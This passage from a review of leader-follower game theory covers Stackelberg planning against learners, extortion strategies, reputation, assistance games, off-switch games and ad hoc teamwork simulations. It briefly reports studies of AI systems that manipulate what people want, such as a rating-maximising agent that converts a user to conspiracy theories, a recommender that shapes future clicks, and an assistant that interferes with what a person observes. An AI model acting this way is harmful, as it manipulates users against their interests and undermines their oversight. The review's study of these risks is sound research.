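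The planner can succeed if it knows more about how the learner adapts. For example, Zhang and colleagues solve the case of a learner that has two actions and improves its payoff at every step. In the quality game, an agent that did not know how much careless work a person would accept could hold its reliability steady and watch whether the person came to rely on it more or less. Repeating this at other levels of reliability would narrow down the threshold at which the person's reliance starts to grow. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the planner then allow for error. If the threshold is between 48 and 52 per cent, for example, the agent should be careful at least 53 per cent of the time.

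Such tests can take very long with a mean-based learner, because the planner may have to play each new commitment until it outweighs everything that came before. If each test has to last as long as all earlier play together, and the first takes one round, then 20 tests take more than 500,000 rounds. Brown and colleagues proved that in some games the number of rounds needed against a mean-based learner grows exponentially with the number of actions, whereas the planner can learn enough from any learner with no swap regret in a manageable time. Learners who keep their regret low over every stretch of play, and so adapt quickly to change, are also much easier to test. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) aims instead for a commitment that is better than similar ones, which the planner can look for by making small changes.

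Even a planner with complete information may be unable to compute the best plan. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best sequence of actions against a mean-based learner, unless P = NP (which would make many seemingly hard problems easy). But the best one-shot commitment is easy to compute. Their proof uses specially built games in which the number of actions grows with the length of play, so it doesn't rule out planning in a game as small as the one above. For a large task, the result gives a planner a practical reason to settle for the Stackelberg payoff.

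Steering need not harm the learner. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), a mediator first learns the players' payoffs and then guides them with recommendations and payments. One test used the stag hunt, where two players do best by cooperating but a player who tries it alone does badly. The mediator has to compensate players for the risk of following its advice only as long as their partner might not follow it. Once both do, each receives only a bonus for complying.

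### Committing to a reaction

A leader who commits to a policy, as in the reverse Stackelberg game from the first section, can attach a different consequence to each of the follower's actions. The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can change the outcome. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

A leader who commits to a fixed action cannot get the follower to cooperate, because the follower always gets more by defecting. The leader therefore does best by committing to defect, and both get 1. If the leader can respond to the follower's choice, it can instead commit to cooperating when the follower does and defecting otherwise. The follower then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates and both get 3.

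The leader can also use its policy to take more. If it answers cooperation with cooperation slightly more than one time in three, the follower averages a little over 1 by cooperating and exactly 1 by defecting. The follower therefore cooperates, and the leader averages almost 4.33. Their combined payoff falls from 6 to about 5.33, and nearly all the benefit of cooperation goes to the leader. In general, the leader can secure any outcome that gives the follower more than the best it could get under the leader's harshest punishment.

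Under this kind of policy, the leader must see the follower's action before reacting. Partners who act at the same time can do this if they interact repeatedly, because each can react in the next round. The policy must also stay fixed. Chasnov and colleagues point out that a person who noticed a machine's strategy could start to reason about policies too, and the machine could then reason about the person's policy, in principle without end.

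### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce an unfair division with a rule that looks back only one round. A player's surplus is the amount by which their payoff exceeds 1, the payoff from mutual defection. To get three times the partner's surplus, a player starts from 1 after cooperating or 0 after defecting, adds 1/26 of the difference between their own surplus and three times the partner's, and cooperates in the next round with the resulting probability. After mutual cooperation, for example, the probability is 1 + (2 − 6)/26, or about 85 per cent.

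The rule works because, over a long game, its user's average rate of cooperation must be the same whether it is measured in the current round or the next one. The added terms therefore average zero, so the user's average surplus is three times the partner's, whatever the partner does.

| Partner cooperates | User of the rule averages | Partner averages |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
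| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A partner who adapts to maximise its own payoff ends up always cooperating and gets 1.91 a round, instead of the 3 that mutual cooperation would bring. Press and Dyson conclude that only a partner who understands what the other is doing can do better. Such a partner can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve, which lowers its own payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73.

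Whether the refusal works depends on who adapts. Refusing only loses points against an extortionate program that never changes, but a partner who refuses steadily can become the leader if the extortioner adjusts its terms to raise its own payoff. *Outlearning extortioners* examines "unbending" strategies of this kind, which make offering fair terms the extortioner's best response. But people do not always hold out. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortionate programs did better than generous ones against people who played long enough and knew they faced a computer.

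### Reputation with short-lived partners

A policy or action can influence a partner only after the partner has come to expect it. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) studies a long-lived player who meets a series of partners, each concerned only with the present round. The partners believe there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always takes the single action it would most like to commit to. Levine and Fudenberg proved that, in every Nash equilibrium, a sufficiently patient player then gets a payoff at least close to what that commitment would earn.

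The quality game shows why. Suppose an agent serves a new person each round, everyone can see its past work, and people initially think there is a 1 per cent chance that it is always careful. A person works alone only if they think careful work is no more than 50 per cent likely. If the agent is careful in such a round, the probability that it is always careful at least doubles. After six such rounds the probability is at least 64 per cent, and from then on everyone relies on the agent. An agent that is careful every time goes unused in at most six rounds, so it averages at least 1.88 points over 100 rounds. Without the initial 1 per cent chance, a patient player's equilibrium payoff can be anything above a much lower minimum, according to Manea's *Reputation*. In this game, that minimum is 1.

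The result fits a robot that serves strangers at an airport better than an assistant with one long-term user. A long-term user may also plan for later rounds, and as the section on shared interests explained, a reputation may be worth very little when both partners are patient.

The partners also have to see what the agent does. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result must be modified when players do not move at the same time, because partners may then be unable to tell some of the long-lived player's strategies apart. For example, a person who never hands over a task cannot tell a careful agent from a careless one. People may also leave too soon. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) shows that even a patient player may be unable to build a reputation if play may end for good before partners have had time to learn. An agent that needs six rounds to prove itself will not build a reputation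 if people stop using it after three.

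## Theory: who should lead when the partners know different things

Most of the games so far assume that both partners know what each outcome is worth. Suppose instead that a person and a robot must settle on one of two conventions. One is worth 10 to each partner and the other is worth nothing, but only the person knows which is which. If the person leads, they choose the good convention, the robot matches it, and each gets 10. If the robot leads, it must guess, and each gets 5 on average. Giving the robot a hint that is right 80 per cent of the time would raise that average to 8.

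If both partners knew the same things, either could lead equally well. Here the informed partner should lead, at least if leading means committing to an action. The robot could also lead without loss by committing to a policy of matching whatever the person does. Either way, the person's knowledge has to reach the robot before it acts.

People can easily trust an informed leader who shares their interests. In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, Hermalin (1998) asks how a leader can get rational people to follow her when she has reasons to mislead them. According to *Leadership and Information* (Komai, Stegeman and Hermalin, 2007), a leader who differs from her followers only in having exclusive information can bring about the best possible outcome, even when everyone is tempted to leave the work to others, if she reveals only part of what she knows.

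For example, suppose two partners can each work on a project. Working lowers the worker's own payoff by 4 and adds v to both partners' payoffs, where v is equally likely to be 0, 3 or 6. Only the leader knows v. A follower who knew that v was 3 would not work, because working would take away 4 and add only 3. For the same reason, the leader would not work alone, so both would get nothing. But a follower who doesn't know v and sees the leader working can infer that v is 3 or 6, which averages 4.5, and so works too. If v is 3, each partner then gets 2.

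The leader's example has to convince the follower. If v were 3 with probability 3/4 and 6 with probability 1/4, its average would be only 3.75, and the follower would stay idle. Komai and Stegeman (2010), in *Leadership based on asymmetric information*, find that followers ignore a leader who lacks credibility, which leads to very inefficient results.

### When each partner knows something

Often the person knows the goal and the robot knows its own abilities. Suppose a box has to go to one of two rooms, and the robot can try to lift it or push it. Only the person knows which room is right, and only the robot knows which method will work. The pair gets 10 if the room and the method are both right, and 0 otherwise.

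| Who decides | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Human decides room and method | 5 |
| Robot decides room and method | 5 |
| Human decides room, robot decides method | 10 |

A single leader who makes every decision wastes the other partner's knowledge. In this example, each partner can instead lead on the part they know about. This is harder when the parts depend on each other. If the person prefers the upstairs room but would accept the other one if the robot cannot climb stairs, the person needs to find out whether it can before committing to a room. They could ask or watch the robot, as in some of the experiments described later.

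*Leadership Coordination and Corporate Culture* (2012) finds that a resolute leader helps an organisation to coordinate but reduces the flow of information from followers. One remedy is to return the lead to the better-informed partner. In the game that *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses, the human sends a signal and the robot responds. If the robot defers, the human then decides whether to switch it off.

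*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies an AI system that can defer to a person who can switch it off, when each may know something the other does not. The system always has an incentive to defer if the person knows everything it knows. But in some cases, giving the person more information makes the system defer less.

An assistant may also have to communicate its knowledge through its actions. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that this may require interfering with what the person observes, even when the assistant has exactly the person's goals. In *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022), a person steering a robot arm knows whether they want a notepad or a marker, while the robot knows how it will interpret their commands. The person has to learn the robot's convention before they can convey their goal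 efficiently.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The standard model of a person who knows the goal and a robot that does not comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers now usually call such models assistance games. The game consists of:

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each partner;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state s and the two actions a_H and a_R;
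- a set of possible values for a parameter θ, which represents the human's goal and which only the human observes;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both partners receive;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both partners know;
- a discount factor, which sets the weight of later rewards.

The robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, so even without separate incentives to learn or teach, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it to the robot.

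Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their behaviour, assuming that they act optimally as if alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person facing a robot that learns this way can often do better by acting differently. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

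| Person makes | Robot then makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. A person who considers the robot's response makes one of each whenever 51 is the largest of the three totals, which happens when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). At θ = 0.49, making one of each lowers the value of the person's own output by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's output by 4.1.

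The average gain in this example is small, from 69 to about 69.3, because teaching changes the person's choice in only 11 per cent of cases. The difference was clearer in simulations where a robot watched a demonstration on a grid and then had to find the rewards itself. Expert demonstrators went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, whereas teaching demonstrators also visited other good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn goals, teaching gave better results on all three measures. The demonstrators were programs, so the simulations show what a person would gain by teaching but don't test whether people actually teach.

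### The person acts first but adapts

In the paperclip game, the human leads in terms of actions, because the human acts first and the robot responds. But the robot leads in terms of policies, because the designer fixes its learning rule before the human does anything. The human is then the follower who adapts, as in a reverse Stackelberg game. The human still decides what the pair should make, but has to express it through a demonstration that suits the robot's rule.

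The proof for common-payoff games applies to policies as well as actions, so a robot that commits to the best learning rule can still reach the best outcome if the person best-responds. The designer has to choose a rule that lets people teach the robot well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be, and let a simulated human adapt to each version. An intermediate expectation worked best. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from a demonstration. If it expected perfect behaviour, many different goals implied the same path, so the human could not show it which goal was right.

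The best pair of policies also requires the partners to coordinate perfectly before the human learns the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible" to program both partners this way in practice. They expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour to teach the agent, and warn designers to allow for this.

### Literal and pedagogic people

If people teach, a robot might do better by expecting them to. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) combines the game with models of human cognition so that the robot can expect teaching. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve the game. In its solutions to larger problems, the human teaches and the robot interprets the behaviour as teaching.

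But the robot may be wrong about the person. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal human, who simply pursues the goal, from a pedagogic human, who acts to teach a robot that expects literal behaviour. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the human is teaching.

In one of their examples, a robot watches a person to find out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to make the point. Suppose the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and that crossing it is worth 5 if allowed and −1 if not. After seeing the person on the pavement, a literal robot still thinks there is a one in three chance that the grass is allowed, and crosses. A pedagogic robot is certain that it is forbidden,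 and stays off. Their average payoffs are:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 2 | 2.5 |
| Literal person | 2 | 1.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs have this ranking in every common-payoff game, though some may tie:

1. The pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person, so with such a person it does at least as well as a literal robot.
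2. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, because teaching is by definition an improvement for that robot.
3. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so with such a person it does at least as well as a pedagogic robot.

A literal robot with a pedagogic person therefore never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The literal assumption is safer in the sense that, when it is wrong, the result is at least as good as when the pedagogic assumption is wrong. This does not mean that a designer should always choose it, because the theorem does not compare how much each error loses relative to the right assumption. In the grass example, expecting the person to teach gains 0.5 if they do and loses 0.75 if they do not, so it is the better bet if the designer is more than 60 per cent sure that they will.

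Milli and Dragan used demonstrations by 60 online participants, taken from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, to see how real people fit the models. Each participant moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted 2 points, which made eight possible sets of rewards for the robot to tell apart. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would watch and the learner's points would be added to their own.

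As the theorem predicts, a pedagogic robot inferred the rewards less accurately from the first group than a literal robot did from the second. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with the people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not significant. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of people in the first group, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 per cent in the second, apparently because some people who were meant to teach just did the task.

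Simulations suggest that this mixture explains part of the result. When every simulated teacher used each model for half of their moves, the pedagogic robot was 97 per cent accurate. When the mixture varied between individuals as it did among the participants, its accuracy fell to 90 per cent. Neither mixture had much effect on the literal robot. But a pedagogic robot with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one, so the participants must also have departed from the model in other ways. Milli and Dragan think the main reason to prefer a literal robot is that it is robust to such unknown departures.

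Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's behaviour more accurately and still be worse for inferring their goals. If people take an action for only one goal, the robot can identify that goal even when the model is wrong about the action. But errors about actions that fit several goals can mislead the robot.

### A robot that cannot be corrected

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pedagogic assumption by arguing that it gives people more control. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each, the person first. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each new block earns a point if placed correctly and loses one if not.

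Let b be the robot's initial probability that the person wants the first shape. If the person places a block at the side, a literal robot raises this to 2b/(1 + b), because someone building the second shape would have started at the side only half the time. If b is below one third, the result is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the second shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side, which also completes the second shape, so a person who wants the first shape cannot get it when b is this low.

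A pedagogic robot interprets a block at the side as a signal for the first shape and a block on top as a signal for the second. The person can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first, and gives up nothing by signalling because each signal is also a correct move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that such a robot and a person who teaches are in an optimal equilibrium in every game where people can signal each goal this clearly without giving anything up. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) also studies a robot that cannot see the person's goal, but this robot's aim from the start is to empower the person.

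The block game still follows Milli and Dragan's ranking. With b at 0.2, a literal robot averages 1.6 points with either kind of person, while a pedagogic robot averages 2 with a pedagogic person and 1.2 with a literal one. In a single encounter, the pedagogic assumption is therefore better only if the person is more than 50 per cent likely to teach. Repeated play strengthens the case for it, because a literal person whose robot misreads a block at the side can learn to start on top next time, whereas a person who wants the first shape from a literal robot cannot improve the result by learning. The number of points lost to a wrong assumption thus depends on whether the person will adapt. So far, the evidence for the pedagogic robot's advantage in this task comes from calculations, not trials with people.

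### Letting the person set the pace

Two recent studies of assistance games make the human the leader. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an assistant who play many rounds. In each round, the person learns what they currently want and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before responding. Both then see the reward.

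The pair's shortfall comes mainly from weaknesses in the person's plan for the two of them and from the time the assistant takes to catch up whenever that plan changes. The person should therefore change the plan rarely, and the assistant should adapt fast. As in the earlier work on learning speed, the slower partner leads, and here that partner also knows the goal.

In the long run, the method guarantees the pair at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless RP = NP (the counterpart of P = NP for randomised algorithms). Halving the bound on the shortfall from this level per round takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the partners agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes. The method also requires the human to do a demanding computation that no ordinary user would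 carry out. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case in which the assistant also has private knowledge.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested a human-led design with real people in *AssistanceZero*. They built a model of how people play Minecraft, held it fixed, and trained an assistant to best-respond to it. The assistant had to help build a house without seeing the plan, which was one of more than 10^400 possibilities. When paired with the simulated person, it built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced that person's actions from 245 to 179.

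Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them. Each participant built only one house with each assistant, so the study measures how well the assistant adapted to people but provides little evidence of how people would adapt to it over time.

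### Goals that people do not know or that change

Assistance games give the lead to the human because the human knows the goal. One objection is that people often learn what they want only by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a person who repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value. The robot sees each choice and may override it, but only the person sees how good the result was.

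A robot that assumes the person already knows which option is best, and so picks whatever they have chosen most often, can leave the pair permanently stuck with a poor one. If the robot instead allows for the person still learning, it does better by leading first and following later. It tries options on the person's behalf, watches which ones they then choose, and settles on the apparent favourite. Chan and colleagues prove that this can work in the long run if the person chooses the option with the best average result so far more often than any other.

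A robot can most easily help people whose choices are informative, even if they choose badly. Suppose one option succeeds 80 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and a person stays with an option after a success and switches after a failure. Alone, the person uses the better option three quarters of the time and succeeds in 70 per cent of rounds. But the robot can infer from whether the person stays or switches whether the last choice succeeded. It can therefore learn as well as if it saw the results, and the pair's success rate can approach 80 per cent.

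People who know their goals may still give bad orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) shows that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers and serves their preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. A robot that adapts to a person's goal may therefore have to depart from their instructions.

A second objection is that an agent can change what people want. The original model rules this out by keeping θ fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, a system can show a man conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. An agent that maximises his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans for more than two rounds. Even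 an agent that doesn't openly lead, such as a recommender system that adapts to every click, can learn to influence future clicks.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but if he had started as a believer, the agent would keep showing him conspiracy theories forever. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences should count, and all of them either allow undesirable influence or are so cautious that the agent often does nothing. Shorter planning horizons remove some incentives to influence people but can create others. The payoffs alone are not enough to decide which preferences should count, because the same numbers also fit stories in which the influence seems welcome. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when a person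 changes.

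## Simulations: agents that lead, follow or test their partner

Partners who work together repeatedly often already have a convention, which may not be the best one. An agent that knows a better convention has to work out whether it can get its partner to adopt it, and how. Researchers in ad hoc teamwork study such problems largely in simulation. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines the field as designing agents that cooperate with new teammates without prior coordination. The agent cannot reprogram its teammate, but its actions may influence what the teammate does.

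### Leading a teammate away from a poor convention

*Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) pairs a new agent with an older one that nobody can easily modify, such as a trading program on which a firm depends. The two receive the same payoff, act at the same time and cannot communicate. The older agent chooses the best response to the new agent's last action, on the assumption that the new agent will repeat it.

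| | Follower: A | Follower: B | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: A | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader: B | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Leader: C | 0 | 33 | 40 |

Both partners start by playing A, which gives the pair 25, although both playing C would give 40. On the direct route, the leader switches to C while the follower is still playing A, so the pair gets nothing for one round. The follower then switches to C as well. On the gradual route, the leader plays B first, and the pair gets 10. In the next round, the leader plays C and the follower plays B, which gives 33. The follower then switches to C, and the pair gets 40.

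Stone and colleagues compare routes by their total shortfall from 40, counting the opening round at A. The shortfall is 15 + 40 = 55 for the direct route and 15 + 30 + 7 = 52 for the gradual route. The gradual route takes a round longer but has the smaller shortfall because it avoids the worst mismatch. In the two rounds after the opening, a pair that stayed at A would earn 50 points, against 43 for the gradual route and 40 for the direct one. After three rounds, both routes are ahead, with 83 points for the gradual route and 80 for the direct one, against 75 for staying at A.

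To find the cheapest route in any such game, Stone and colleagues use a dynamic programme, which solves a long problem by first solving its shorter endings. It works here because the follower's next action depends only on the leader's last one:

1. If the leader has just played C, the follower plays C next and the pair loses nothing more.
2. If the leader has just played B, the follower plays B next. The leader does best to play C, which loses 7.
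3. If the leader has just played A, the follower plays A next. Playing C loses 40 now and nothing later, while playing B loses 30 now and 7 later. B is cheaper, at 37, and the opening round brings the total to 52.

The programme can stop early because optimal routes are short. If the leader played the same action twice before the pair reached the best outcome, it could do better by skipping the rounds in between. Much the same argument applies to the follower. With x actions for the leader and y for the follower, the pair therefore reaches the best outcome after at most min(x, y) rounds, counting the opening one. The limit in this game is three rounds, which is how long the gradual route takes. The computing time grows only with the cube of the number of actions.

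Stone and colleagues specially constructed games of every size that need the full min(x, y) rounds, but none of their 1,000 random games with ten actions each needed more than five rounds. Still, taking intermediate steps beat the direct jump from at least one starting point in 928 of those random games, compared with 44 of 1,000 games with three actions each.

### Teammates with long memories or shaky hands

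A follower may remember the leader's last three actions, not just the last one, and best-respond to their mixture. The leader must then play C twice before the follower leaves A, so the direct route has a total cost of 95. On the gradual route, the leader must play B twice and then C three times, for a total cost of 96. The paper gives 106 because of an error in the first term. The direct route now has a slightly lower cost because the leader has to overcome the follower's memory only once.

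Leading loses more points when the follower has a long memory. A follower who remembered 100 rounds at A would switch only after the leader had played C for 39 rounds, during which the pair would earn nothing. Compared with staying at A, the pair would lose 975 points and need another 65 rounds at C to recover them. A leader with few rounds left should therefore not try to change an old habit.

Planning also becomes harder, because the programme must track every sequence of actions the follower might remember, and the number of these sequences grows exponentially with the length of the memory. On a laptop of the time, the programme solved games with 60 actions per player in under 30 seconds when the follower remembered one action, but it could handle only four actions per player when the follower remembered five. Agmon and Stone (2012) proved in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings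 with Multiple Teammates* that the problem with longer memories is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP.

When the follower has a longer memory, the leader can also benefit from an indirect route. *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which the leader moves through two new actions, returns to its original action for one round, and then moves to its final action. The return leaves the follower remembering a particular mixture of actions, and its best response to that mixture is a useful intermediate step. This example disproved the 2009 paper's conjecture about how long such routes can be.

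If the follower sometimes acts at random, the leader may have to aim for a different outcome. In one game, the best outcome is worth 100 and another is worth 99, but the leader's action for the second loses less when the follower picks the wrong action. If the follower acts at random 40 per cent of the time, aiming for the first outcome yields 93.8 on average and aiming for the second yields 94.1, so the leader should aim for the second.

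A better-informed agent can also lead by changing what its partner knows. In a second model from the 2013 paper, a teacher and a learner take turns choosing among options that succeed with fixed probabilities. The teacher knows that the options succeed 50, 40 and 16 per cent of the time. The learner can use only the last two, and always picks the one with the better record so far. Suppose bad luck has made the 16 per cent option look better. The teacher can correct this by using the 40 per cent option itself, but it then gives up its own best option for that turn. With one turn left for each partner, the pair averages 0.656 successes if the teacher does this and 0.66 if it doesn't. With two turns each, teaching is better, averaging 1.354 successes compared with 1.32.

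### Larger teams

A leader with one follower can always reach the best outcome in these games by playing its part in that outcome and waiting for the follower to respond. Agmon and Stone show that this fails with two followers. In their example, each follower responds to what both teammates did last. The table gives the team's payoff when the leader plays the better of its two actions.

| | Second follower: stay | Second follower: move |
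|---|---|---|
| First follower: stay | 8 | 6 |
| First follower: move | 4 | 20 |

Both followers start at "stay". The team's payoff would fall from 8 to 4 if only the first moved, and to 6 if only the second did. Each expects the other to stay, so neither moves, whichever action the leader takes. The team remains at 8 when it could get 20. Von Stengel and Zamir found the same obstacle in games with several followers, who still have to coordinate with one another.

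Agmon and Stone show that a team of any size can get stuck in this way if it has at least two followers, so adding leaders may not help. The leader must then find the best outcome it can reach, which may be a cycle, since followers who react to one another can keep changing their actions. When followers remember two rounds instead of one, the best outcome becomes reachable in one of Agmon and Stone's examples and unreachable in another.

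An agent may also be unsure whether a teammate is a follower or another leader. Agmon, Barrett and Stone (2014), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams*, note that in a team of two, a wrong guess only means the team earns fewer points on its way to the best outcome. In a team of four, a wrong guess can lower the team's score permanently. Their example has one leader, two known followers and a fourth member of unknown type. If the fourth member is also a leader but the first leader mistakes it for a follower, the two leaders' actions send the followers into a cycle that averages 3.5 points a round instead of 20, and neither leader can get them out.

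Such traps were rare in ten million randomly generated games. Mistaking a follower for a leader kept the team from its best reachable outcome in 27,618 games, compared with 88 for mistaking a fellow leader for a follower. A leader can adjust once it notices the mistake, whereas a simple follower keeps responding to the last thing it saw. Agmon and colleagues acknowledge that random games may not resemble real tasks, but the asymmetry suggests that an agent unsure of its partner should be slower to assume that the partner will lead than that it will follow.

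### Why training with fixed partners produces a follower

In all these models, the leader knows how its teammate adapts. Many newer agents instead learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earn more reward. What they learn depends on the partners they train with. A common method is to train many separate teams, each of which settles on its own convention, and then train a "generalist" agent to work with members of all the teams.

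Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, point out that this method turns the generalist into a follower. The partners from the first step never change, so they act as leaders, and the generalist gets the most reward by identifying each partner's convention and joining it. Because it never meets a partner that could switch to a better convention, it follows a poor one as readily as a good one.

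The earlier game, in which convention A is worth 10 and B is worth 7, shows what the generalist misses. Suppose the game lasts 20 rounds and the partner is using B. If the agent plays B throughout, the pair earns 140. If the agent tries A in the first round, the pair earns nothing in that round. The total is then 190 if the partner switches to A in reply, or 133 if the partner stays with B and the agent returns to it. The test gains 50 or loses 7, so it is worthwhile if the partner is more than about 12 per cent likely to switch. Fixed partners never switch, so an agent trained with them loses points on every test and learns not to test.

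### ConventionPlay

Sriraman and colleagues change the training partners. Their method builds three levels of agent:

- **Level 0** agents each follow one fixed convention. The program trains 30 or 40 of them separately, pairs every agent with every other, and groups them by who scores well with whom. Each group counts as a convention.
- **Level 1** agents can adapt, but only within a capability set, a selection of at least two conventions that never includes all of them. Each one trains with level 0 agents from its own set.
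- **The level 2** agent trains with partners from both lower levels. It does not know which kind it has met, or which conventions an adaptive partner can manage.

The capability sets make testing necessary. If every adaptive partner could follow every convention, the agent could insist on the best one until it was clear that the partner was rigid. With limited partners, the agent has to find the best convention that this partner supports. In a workshop version of the paper, Sriraman and colleagues compare this to two strangers who speak overlapping sets of languages and try a few before settling on one.

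The simulations used three environments to test the agent. The first is a matching game with eight actions and 20 rounds, in which each agent sees its partner's last three actions. In the second, Point Mass Rendezvous, two agents move around a plane and have to meet at one of six landmarks, committing to one before they see any reward for it. The third, Task-Relay, imitates a factory where two agents build an object in one of five ways, such as welding or riveting. Only one agent can hold the object at a time, and changing tools takes time, so one should prepare the next tool while the other works.

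Each environment had versions where the conventions were equally valuable, where some were better than others, and where all differed in value. The table gives average scores for the last version, as a percentage of each task's possible range. The "best rival" is whichever of seven other trained agents scored highest in that case. The adaptive partners are level 1 agents that the ConventionPlay agent did not train with. Even perfect play would score well below 100%, because many partners cannot follow the best convention.

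| | Rigid partners: best rival | Rigid partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best rival | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Rendezvous | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

Across the versions in which conventions differ in value, Sriraman and colleagues report that ConventionPlay gains 10 to 50 per cent with adaptive partners and loses 0 to 5 per cent with rigid ones. The loss was sometimes larger. In the version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with rigid partners, while the best rival scored 81.3.

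Testing delays coordination with a partner that will not adapt. When a rigid partner in the matching game held to the least valuable convention, most rival agents joined it within 1 to 3 rounds, while the ConventionPlay agent first spent 3 to 6 rounds trying other actions. In a further test, partners could adapt for a limited number of rounds and then repeated their last action for the rest of the game. ConventionPlay did slightly worse than the leading rivals when partners stopped adapting early, but its advantage grew the longer partners could adapt.

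This agent has no fixed role in the leader-follower model. It leads for a few rounds, then keeps leading or starts to follow, depending on how its partner responds. Testing the partner this way risks little because the payoffs are shared and a failed test wastes only the rounds it takes. The robots of Nikolaidis and colleagues that estimate a person's willingness to adapt work similarly.

### When each agent waits for the other

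In Task-Relay, many pairs of followers deadlocked and got no work done, because each agent repeated actions that committed it to nothing while it waited for the other to choose. Waiting had worked in training, where each agent's partners always chose for it.

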